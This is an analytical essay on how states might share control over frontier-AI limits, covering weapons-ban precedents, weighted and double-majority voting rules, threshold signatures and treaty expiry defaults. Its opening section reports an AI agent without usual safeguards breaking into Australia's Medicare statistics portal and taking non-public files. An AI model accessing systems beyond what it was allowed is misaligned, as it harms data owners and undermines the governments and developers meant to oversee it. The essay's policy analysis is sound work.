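Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics from Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

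OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Albanese then announced it and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

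The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

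Australia has an AI Safety Institute, and its government can summon a senior executive to a hearing. Yet it learned of the incident only when the company that had caused it chose to disclose it. Supporters of binding votes can fairly ask how a poorer state would have found out.

But the harm was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI, not the US government, controlled the information, and Australia caused some of the delay itself. A vote on the training ceiling would not have brought the news sooner, but a duty to report incidents might have. Australia is considering such a duty in its own law, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. States with less power over American companies might do better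 with an international reporting rule, and the Medicare case supports giving them a vote on that rule more clearly than a vote on the ceiling.

### Consent and compliance

Another argument for binding votes is that states obey rules more willingly when they helped make them. The lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states tend to obey rules they believe came from a proper process, even when nobody can force them to.

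Some experimental evidence supports this idea, though it comes from individuals. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had people play a game in which each player could gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Groups voted on whether to fine such betrayals, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote and decided at random. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Governments answer to voters, companies and armies, so the effect may be much weaker among states.

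The regime may also need the compliance of states that build no frontier AI, even though they own only a small part of the world's AI computing power. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Three of their four claims concern how companies build and use models. Some of these countries could host supercomputers or cloud data centres that train highly capable systems. Some supply workers who rate models' answers, and developers use those ratings in training. People in any of these countries could also modify powerful models that a developer has released openly.

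Abungu and colleagues say that a country's domestic rules would matter under certain conditions, such as if it hosted the relevant computers or if human feedback remained important to training. A strict ceiling could plausibly bring about the first condition, because a company that cannot train a model in California would have a reason to look for a data centre elsewhere. A government that had voted for the ceiling would presumably be more willing to close that data centre than one that had only been sent the rules.

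The same reasoning creates a problem for majority voting. A developer state that loses a vote has not consented to the result either, and the regime needs its compliance more than any other state's. If consent makes states obey, that favours rules both groups accept over rules the larger group can impose on the smaller one.

### Being heard without a vote

States that build no frontier AI might get what they want by persuasion. *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes roughly this approach. It looks for ways to give the "Global AI Majority", its term for countries disadvantaged by the AI divide, more influence and better access to AI while respecting developer states' security and commercial concerns. It proposes aligning interests, designing institutions for participation and providing assurance that wider access is safe. Its near-term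 steps include internet connections, national data infrastructure, education, and stronger regional bodies that could give these countries more say.

A developer state could accept most of that without giving up control over any threshold. This worries supporters of binding votes, who think a government with no vote can be thanked for its contribution and then ignored. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, the two-member Executive Council could reject every amendment the other parties proposed.

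Abungu and colleagues are more hopeful about persuasion. They argue that countries of the global south have long shaped multilateral rules, partly through the narratives they adopt. They discuss the idea that public health should come before intellectual property, which influenced international patent rules. The campaign for it led to a 2001 World Trade Organization (WTO) declaration on medicines. But the WTO normally decides by consensus, so these countries could also have blocked a result they disliked, which makes their success poor evidence that persuasion works without formal power.

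Persuasion could also work against a strict ceiling. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. If a majority believed this, it might vote to raise the ceiling, and some supporters of binding votes would then regret asking for them.

The World Internet Conference looks for ways to deter countries from ignoring other states. It complains that some major countries can dominate important agendas or withdraw from them. To discourage what its report calls arbitrary withdrawal, it proposes continuously assessing each state's participation and compliance and tying the results to that state's international reputation. It also recommends hearings at which states would review how major decisions were made, and heavier duties for the leading developers, with affected parties able to supervise those developers.

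Hearings would at least force a developer state to give reasons in public. The threat to its reputation looks weaker. In February the United States was almost alone in opposing a research panel, so a poor assessment would probably not keep it in a regime it disliked. A poor assessment might have more effect on China, which has presented itself at the UN as the defender of developing countries.

### Whom a state's vote represents

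Giving each state one vote would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much voting power as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous of the 193 UN members would form a majority with less than 5 percent of the world's people. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the all-affected principle, since that principle is about people. A dictatorship's vote also might not express what its population wants.

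Weighting votes by population would deal with the first problem but would help developer states little. The United States and China contain a little over a fifth of humanity, so the other states would still have a large majority. China would also get about four times as many votes as the United States, whereas one vote per state at least keeps the two rivals equal.

A developer veto would not give people in dictatorships a say either. Dahl doubted that international organisations could be democratic. The case for votes can hold if he is right, provided that even unelected governments have some interest in keeping their countries safe.

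Powerful states could also buy votes or coerce voters. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent when it takes a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The increase suggests that Washington values the goodwill of Council members, though it does not prove that any particular vote changed. In 2025, the US also threatened visa restrictions and port fees before a shipping vote at the International Maritime Organization.

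Supporters can reply that governments would only try to buy votes that matter, and that a poor state that traded its vote for aid would still get more than it does from being consulted. Secret ballots would also make it harder for a buyer to check how a state had voted, though they would prevent citizens from checking their own government's vote. Neither reply removes the danger that the United States and China would each assemble a group of dependent states, so that the results would reflect their spending rather than any state's view of the risk.

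### Just votes and feasible votes

The most common objection, that developer states will leave, is about feasibility. It could be correct without showing that binding votes are unjust. G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) discusses a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper can't use the argument to justify himself, because he is the one keeping the child from them. Likewise, other states may be wise to concede a veto to a government that threatens to leave, but the threat does not entitle that government to one.

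The comparison is harsh, since leaving a treaty is normally lawful and a government may sincerely believe that a ceiling would do more harm than good. But it makes clear that, to defend its veto as fair, a developer state would have to show, for instance, that it judges the risks better than others do or that a majority would abuse its votes.

A just voting rule isn't necessarily feasible either. With one vote per state, the two developer states would hold 2 of 193 votes. In the earlier numerical example, a developer state could tolerate at most a 30 percent chance of losing an important vote. One lopsided defeat over a research panel doesn't show how often the United States would lose votes on AI thresholds, but it gives the country little reason to expect its chance of losing to be that low. If a simple majority controlled the training ceiling, the United States would therefore probably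 leave or never join. The people the votes were meant to protect would then have a say over a limit that didn't bind the most dangerous models.

Developer states are more likely to accept votes on lesser matters. A duty to tell another state within days that an AI agent has broken into its systems would constrain a developer state far less than a lower ceiling would, and it would have helped Australia. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, but the Trump administration has made no such offer.

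## The case for a treaty without the developer states, and the record of boycotted weapons bans

If majority votes would drive the United States away, and a veto would let it block any limit it disliked, other states could make a treaty without it. They could adopt a strict limit among themselves, leave the treaty open for signature, and hope that a growing norm eventually persuades the developer states to join. As the only members, they would hold every vote, but the treaty would not bind the developer states.

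Governments banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017, each time without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of an AI treaty see these bans as proof that a majority of states need not wait for the most powerful ones.

### Who wants this for AI

The idea appeals most to middle powers, a loose term for countries such as Canada, Brazil and South Korea that have some international influence but far less than the United States or China. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain,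 France, Japan and India did not sign.

The signatories want mandatory testing and independent evaluation of frontier models. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement names no thresholds and binds nobody. The signatories also haven't said whether states would vote at a meeting of governments or only have a voice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", though a promising one.

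In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest backing such a treaty with economic pressure. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr also want these countries to agree on red lines for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* made a similar case in February 2026, arguing that Washington and Beijing are deadlocked and that middle powers can build a coalition without anyone accusing them of seeking hegemony.

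Some supporters want a full treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of their AI services. As an outsider crossed successive red lines, members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually full economic isolation, and in extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The population condition would be harder to meet. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, and the EU has about 450 million, so the treaty would probably need India or a very long list of other countries.

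The obvious danger is that the United States would pressure members one at a time and offer each a reason to leave early. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold together whichever states were still willing to join.

Even sympathetic observers doubt that middle powers are ready for a treaty without the developer states. At an AI safety meeting in Ottawa in June, an AI policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. BetaKit also noted that the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before, which no middle power could have done. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* calls the response to Canada's wider appeal for middle-power cooperation "distinctly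 patchy".

Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* that such coalitions achieve the most when they focus on narrow issues and avoid confronting the United States and China directly. A ceiling on frontier training is a fairly narrow issue, but pursuing one would mean confronting both countries.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The conference worked under the Assembly's rules, so no state had a veto. On 7 July 2017 it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did.

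The United States, Britain and France explained their boycott in a joint statement the same day. They said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty. They argued that it ignored the international security environment, offered no answer to North Korea's weapons, and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years.

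In October 2018 they issued another statement, this time with Russia and China, rejecting any claim that the treaty was contributing to customary international law, which can bind states through general practice even if they have signed nothing. A state that objects consistently while such a rule is forming can usually escape it, so the five were blocking one way that a norm adopted by others might have come to bind them.

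The nuclear weapons ban treaty took effect in January 2021. It now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). A nuclear-armed state may disarm first and then join, or it may join and destroy its weapons by a deadline. Members can adopt amendments by a two-thirds majority, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A state that joined late would have to accept a text it did not help write, but the other members could not impose new duties on it by vote. An AI treaty could borrow this amendment rule, but it would then be hard to tighten a ceiling for a reluctant member.

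The first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding. Its members were working on a five-year action plan. Their aims included wider membership, a way to verify disarmament, and help for victims of nuclear testing and use, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear war, addressed the conference on 3 December, the day before it was due to end. Any plan the members adopt cannot bind nuclear-armed states, because none has joined the treaty.

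No nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal or softened its doctrine in a way that can plausibly be traced to the treaty, and several have moved in the other direction. In March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, Britain dropped its plan to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling to 260. Russia widened the conditions for nuclear use in its published doctrine in November 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 in 2025. The world total fell over those years from roughly 15,000 to just over 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads.

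Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at the opening of the conference that states were still improving their arsenals and in some cases expanding them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The ban did not cause New START to expire, but it also did not replace the limits that were lost.

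Supporters can fairly reply that five years is a short time. France and China stayed out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons until 1992, more than two decades after it took effect. But that treaty recognised both as nuclear-weapon states, whereas the ban would require them to disarm. Supporters also point to the G20's November 2022 declaration that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". Members of the ban had condemned all nuclear threats at their first meeting five months earlier and may have helped to shape that language, but Russia's threats over Ukraine seem the more likely reason for it.

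### Effects on investors and public opinion

A ban might still work indirectly, by making banks and voters less willing to support the weapons. Campaigners have tried to measure its effect on finance. *Perilous Profiteering* (2021) and *Untenable Investments* (2025), two reports by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, used financial data to identify institutions that lent to or invested in about two dozen companies involved in making nuclear weapons. The number of institutions fell 23 percent, from 338 in the first report to 260 in the second, but the total value of the financing rose from about $685 billion to about $784 billion.

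Those counts have no comparison group, so they cannot show how many institutions left because of the treaty. Some had left long before it, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which began excluding makers of nuclear weapons in 2006. Rising share prices for defence companies probably explain part of the increase in value, but the companies were clearly not short of money. They sell to governments, which can pay for the weapons whether or not private investors approve. AI companies depend much more on private capital, so a stigma among investors could harm them more if it spread to the American investors who supply most of that capital.

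The evidence on public opinion comes mainly from survey experiments. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection and has not joined the treaty. About 75 percent supported joining, and showing people arguments against the treaty did not turn a majority against it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by the same researchers, found in an experiment on more than 1,200 Americans that criticism of the treaty could reduce support for it.

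Both experiments tested how far people could be talked out of supporting the ban, not whether the ban had changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons. Testing that would require comparable surveys from before 2017 or a group of people who had never heard of the ban. The Japanese result also suggests that public support may not be enough, because the government stayed out of the treaty even though three-quarters of respondents wanted it to join.

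### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine ban has a better record. After talks that required consensus failed to produce a ban, Canada invited willing states in 1996 to negotiate one elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa. The United States took part in the final negotiations and asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay before the main obligations took effect, and a right to withdraw when its supreme interests required it. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

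Even so, American practice stayed close to the treaty for many years. The US military has not used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, except for a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Adam Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) argues that the ban changed what powerful states considered acceptable even though they never joined. This is hard to prove because the United States had stopped using mines six years before the treaty and stopped exporting them in 1992. The norm may have helped keep an existing policy in place.

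The first Trump administration loosened that policy's restrictions in 2020, and the Biden administration restored most of them in 2022. In November 2024, Biden approved the transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. Russia, which, like the United States, has not joined the ban, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

Five members have since left. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. They wanted to be free to use mines if Russia, which had never given them up, invaded. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the treaty doesn't provide for suspension. About 160 members remain.

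The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, citing the political climate among its reasons, so the stigma seems to have influenced a manufacturer in a state that had not joined. In 2023, however, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia was already using its own. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the convention, giving much the same reason as for landmines.

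Each of the withdrawing states feared a state that the treaty did not bind. Finland gave up little by accepting a ban that did not bind Russia while an invasion seemed unlikely, but the ban's value to Finland fell once the danger seemed real. Russia's conduct reduced b, the benefit of belonging in the participation condition, even though the treaty had not changed. Finland's president launched the call for control of frontier AI eight months after his country left the landmine ban. Enthusiasm for a treaty in its first year is therefore weak evidence that a government will stay in it once a non-member becomes threatening.

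### Autonomous weapons

Governments have tried to keep the military powers in the talks on weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They have negotiated for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

Alongside the talks, supporters of new rules have gone to the General Assembly. In December 2023 it passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, in 2024, and 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, in 2025. Despite these large majorities, the United States, a leading military power, voted against in 2025 after voting in favour in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted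 in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, and Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others had proposed formal negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Under the compromise, government experts have two more years to draw up an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

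Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The objecting states may accept binding rules in 2028 that they would never have accepted from a conference they had boycotted. But military technology will have moved on by then, as Brazil's ambassador complained.

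The supporters could also write a treaty elsewhere, as Canada did in 1996. They would probably get stronger rules sooner, but without the United States, Russia and Israel. The nuclear ban is comprehensive, but no state that has nuclear weapons accepts it. The autonomous weapons talks have yet to produce a binding rule, although most of the states that have such weapons have stayed in them.

### Why an AI threshold is different

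A weapons ban does some good even when the great powers stay out, because its members give up their own weapons. Russia has not joined the landmine ban, but the countries that have, including Mozambique, have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

Members of a treaty without the United States and China would have very little frontier training to give up. Those two countries released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Even a treaty joined by every other country would have covered only about 15 percent of these models. If it adopted the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would mostly hold back companies that are trying to catch up, such as France's Mistral, and widen the American and Chinese lead.

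The nuclear ban is the closest of these precedents because nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under earlier treaties. The ban therefore required little new of them and took no warheads out of service. There is also the least evidence that it changed the behaviour of non-members.

The danger also differs. Each landmine destroyed removes a small part of the harm, but if superintelligence could cause human extinction, a single project outside the treaty could undo every member's restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes this point about its own proposal. It adds that when only some countries join, the most cautious developers slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. This could leave the world worse off than having no treaty.

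The objection is weaker for limits on use than for limits on training. A group of states could bar hospitals, banks and ministries on their territory from running models that have failed certain tests, and the rule would protect their people from some accidents even if the developer states ignored it. It would not keep out a pathogen designed with an American model, or an AI agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal from abroad.

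Norms also spread less easily when treaty members depend on the product they are condemning. Mexico could condemn nuclear weapons without giving up anything it bought or used. Most of the governments, companies and schools that would have to give up frontier models already rely on American technology, and Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, the Spanish version of a *Financial Times* column, predicts that AI will deepen that dependence. A government might sign a treaty condemning models above a threshold and keep buying them, which would do little to strengthen the norm.

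Supporters reply that the members could restrain outsiders in other ways, through their control of large markets, possible sites for data centres, and suppliers on which AI chips depend. MIRI argues that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls the supply of chips. But the coalition it describes includes the United States and China from an early stage, and those two and their partners could restrain smaller holdouts. Under a treaty without the developer states, the smaller states would have to restrain the two largest.

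Cutting off a developer state's chip supply, if it could work at all, would depend far more on a few members than on the rest. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If 100 states voted for a cutoff and the Dutch government declined to carry it out, the vote would achieve little. The Netherlands would therefore have much of the power of a veto, even if every member had an equal vote.

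## Designs that divide the power to block

Some designs let both the leading AI states and the other states block a rule, so neither group would have to follow one that the other wrote alone.

Governments have negotiated many rules of this kind. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, reports that in the decades after the Second World War about 45 percent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes. Many use different rules for different bodies or issues. The note calls these voting structures "often hacky and strange", because they tend to come from a particular bargain rather than a theory. A small worked example is therefore useful for seeing what such a rule would do.

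### Weighted votes with a high threshold

Suppose twelve states join a threshold regime. The United States has 30 votes, China has 20, and ten states that do not develop frontier AI have 5 each. The United States and China together hold 50 votes, as do the other ten states. The World Bank's investment insurance agency similarly adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

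Suppose also that a decision needs 85 votes. The United States and China can each block it alone, because the other members have only 70 votes without the United States and 80 without China. When both vote yes, they have 50 votes and need 35 more, or seven of the other ten states. Any four of those ten can therefore block a decision, because the remaining six would bring the total to only 80.

The United States has ten more votes than China, but at this threshold the extra votes give it no more power, because either country can block any decision on its own.

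If the members lowered the threshold to 75, China would lose its veto, because the United States and nine of the ten other states would have enough votes to pass a decision without it. The United States would keep its veto, because the other members, including China, have only 70 votes between them. China would presumably notice this difference before signing, even though the change looks like a modest relaxation for everyone.

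A state can hold votes that never affect a decision. *Voting in the European Union* gives the example of the early European Economic Community, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Because every member except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, their votes in favour always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

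Members would also have to agree on the weights. Organisations that manage trade in a commodity often base them on imports and exports, which are easy to measure. Using computing power, the obvious measure for AI, would give the United States about 75 votes out of 100 and China about 15, on the figures cited earlier. The United States could then pass by itself anything that needed a simple majority. These weights would also reward governments for building the data centres that the regime is supposed to restrain, so members would probably have to negotiate the weights instead.

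### What the power to block costs

Twelve states voting yes or no can produce 2^12, or 4,096, patterns of votes. With a threshold of 85 votes, a proposal passes only if both developer states and at least seven of the ten others vote yes, which happens in 176 patterns, or 4.3 percent. If each state had one vote and a simple majority decided, a proposal would pass in 1,586 patterns, or 38.7 percent. The table compares several rules for the same twelve states.

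| Rule | Developer states that can block alone | Other states needed to block | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 weighted votes | Both | 4 | 176 (4.3%) |
| Both developer states and 6 of the 10 others | Both | 5 | 386 (9.4%) |
| 75 of 100 weighted votes | United States only | 6 | 649 (15.8%) |
| 7 of 12 equal votes | Neither | 6 | 1,586 (38.7%) |
| 51 of 100 weighted votes | Neither | 10 | 1,837 (44.8%) |

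Counting every pattern equally is a convention for comparing rules. It does not predict how often a proposal would pass, because governments do not vote at random. If each of the twelve states independently had a 90 percent chance of supporting a proposal, it would get the 85 votes it needs about 80 percent of the time. If the United States and China always voted against each other, no proposal would pass.

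The same caution applies to the indices that researchers use to measure voting power. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive and, as *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains, assumes that all coalitions are equally likely. At 85 votes it gives the United States and China about 15 percent of the power each and the ten other states about 70 percent together. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on every possible order in which members could join a coalition one at a time, and measures how often each member turns it into a winning one. It gives the United States and China about 29 percent each and the other ten states 42 percent together. The choice of index can therefore determine whether small states appear to have too much power under this rule or too little.

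Some analysts try to account for politics by leaving out coalitions that would never form. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives an example where the voter with the third-largest weight has more power than the voter with the second-largest, because only the first and third are willing to ally. A realistic analysis of an AI regime would have to make similar exclusions for the United States and China, but there is no voting record on AI limits from which to estimate them.

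The blocking minorities in the table do not depend on these assumptions. Four states can block at 85 votes regardless of how likely they are to vote together.

A high threshold also makes it harder for powerful states to pass measures they want. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech argues that the IMF's 85 percent requirement works against the United States when it wants an active role, because it limits the country's power to get its own policies accepted. In the example, 3,920 voting patterns fail with a threshold of 85 votes, and the United States could rescue only 176 of them by switching from no to yes. With a threshold of 51 votes, 2,259 patterns fail and it could rescue 1,485. A government that mainly fears new restrictions will readily accept this limit on its power, but one that wants to tighten the limits on its rival may not.

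### Requiring a majority in each group

A double majority can produce exactly the same results as weighted votes. If the treaty assigned no weights and instead required the consent of both developer states and seven of the ten others, the same coalitions could pass a decision as can reach 85 votes. A diplomat who welcomed two groups with equal standing but objected to the United States having six times as many votes as Kenya would be objecting to how the rule is presented.

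Presentation still matters in negotiations. Forethought notes that developing countries began to push against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, so they might accept a double majority more readily. In *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007), the Bretton Woods Project proposed a double majority for the IMF, under which decisions would need a majority of member states as well as a majority of weighted votes. An article published by Global Policy Forum argues that this would threaten powerful members less than redistributing votes, because they would keep the votes they use to protect their interests. They would keep their power to block decisions, but they would lose the ability to pass decisions that most members oppose.

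The two rules have different effects once membership changes. A majority of two developer states means both of them, which gives each a veto. If a French company caught up and France joined the group, a majority would be two out of three. China, France and seven of the other states could then tighten a limit over American objections, without any change to the voting rule. The treaty could avoid this by requiring every developer state to agree, but then each newcomer would gain a veto by building a frontier model.

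The treatment of ties matters just as much in such small groups. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has separate chambers for large consumers of the minerals, investors in mining, exporters and developing states. According to Forethought, an important decision needs two-thirds of all members and at least a tie in each chamber. If an AI treaty copied this rule for a chamber of the United States and China, a one-to-one tie would be enough to pass that chamber, so either country's rival and the other states could outvote it.

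The EU's Council combines two counts differently. Most laws need the support of 55 percent of member states (72 percent if the proposal does not come from the Commission), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. At least four members must vote against a proposal to block it on population, so the three largest cannot do so alone. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) finds that this clause has almost no influence on the power indices. It affects very few of the possible coalitions, though it could matter a great deal if three large members wanted to block a proposal.

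If an AI regime required at least four states to block a decision, the United States and China could not stop one even by voting together. Such a rule is less risky for the EU, because national courts apply EU law even to governments that voted no. No court could make a developer state obey a training ceiling in the same way.

### One signature for many states

Aarne and Petrie's chip proposal requires every approver to sign a rule change. A bloc of smaller states could sign as one approver, which would give it the same power to block changes as the United States or China. In a regime with three approvers, the United States, China and the bloc would each hold one key.

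The bloc would have to decide when to sign, since the chip checks only whether the signature is valid. With an existing cryptographic method called a threshold signature, ten states could hold shares of a key so that any seven could sign together but six could not. Requiring seven states has the same effect as the 85-vote rule, and requiring six gives the second row of the table. If all ten had to sign, any one of them could stop a change for the whole world, and a developer state that wanted to block it without taking the blame would need to bribe only one government.

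Developer states might like this arrangement because the number of approvers stays at three whether the bloc has ten members or 190. Negotiations would also be simpler than if every state signed separately. But the arrangement has drawbacks for the bloc's members. If seven of ten agree to sign, the bloc's signature also binds the other three, and members as different as Norway and Niger may find it hard to agree on a common position.

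The closest precedent is the IMF's practice of grouping smaller members behind one director, who casts all their votes. Leech and Leech (2012), in *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, treat this system as a voting body made up of smaller voting bodies. They find that it gives disproportionate power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands, and leaves many other countries "effectively disenfranchised". An AI bloc could avoid part of this problem by giving each member an equal share of the key, so that no member could reach the threshold alone, but a large member could still lead the rest through aid or trade.

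The bloc's signature also matters only while manufacturers keep putting its key into new chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to produce chips independently could gradually leave by making AI chips without the control device, though no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could therefore back its signature with control over supplies. A bloc without them would depend on the developer states' willingness to keep honouring its key.

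### What happens when nobody agrees

The power to block protects whatever rule applies when members fail to agree. Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP stands until 85 votes change it. Even if the United States and China both wanted to raise it to 10^25, any four of the other states could keep it in place.

If the ceiling instead lapses after five years unless 85 votes renew it, the four small states lose their protection, even though the votes and the threshold are the same. They can still vote no, but that would only help to end the ceiling they want to keep. Either developer state could end it alone by voting against renewal.

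One permanent member's veto can end a Security Council measure that needs renewal, but not one that runs indefinitely. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew the mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, according to PBS's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea*. The panel's mandate ended that April after 14 years of renewals, while the sanctions remained in force.

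According to Security Council Report (2024), Russia had proposed a clause under which the sanctions themselves would expire unless the Council renewed them every year. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* records that the United States opposed this. If Washington had accepted the clause, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

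The open-ended sanctions survived, but without the panel it became harder to know who was breaking them. The Arms Control Association says that Russia was itself using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, although the sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms. An AI treaty with a permanent ceiling would have the same weakness if its inspectors' mandate had to be renewed every year, so the mandate should last as long as the ceiling does.

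Proposals for AI differ on whether limits expire by default. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, so its ceiling stands unless the Executive Council changes it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) instead recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. As a variation, Finke suggests letting a designated subset of the parties approve the move to the next phase. Unless the treaty also let this group extend the limits, a single developer state could refuse the extension and wait for the limits to lapse.

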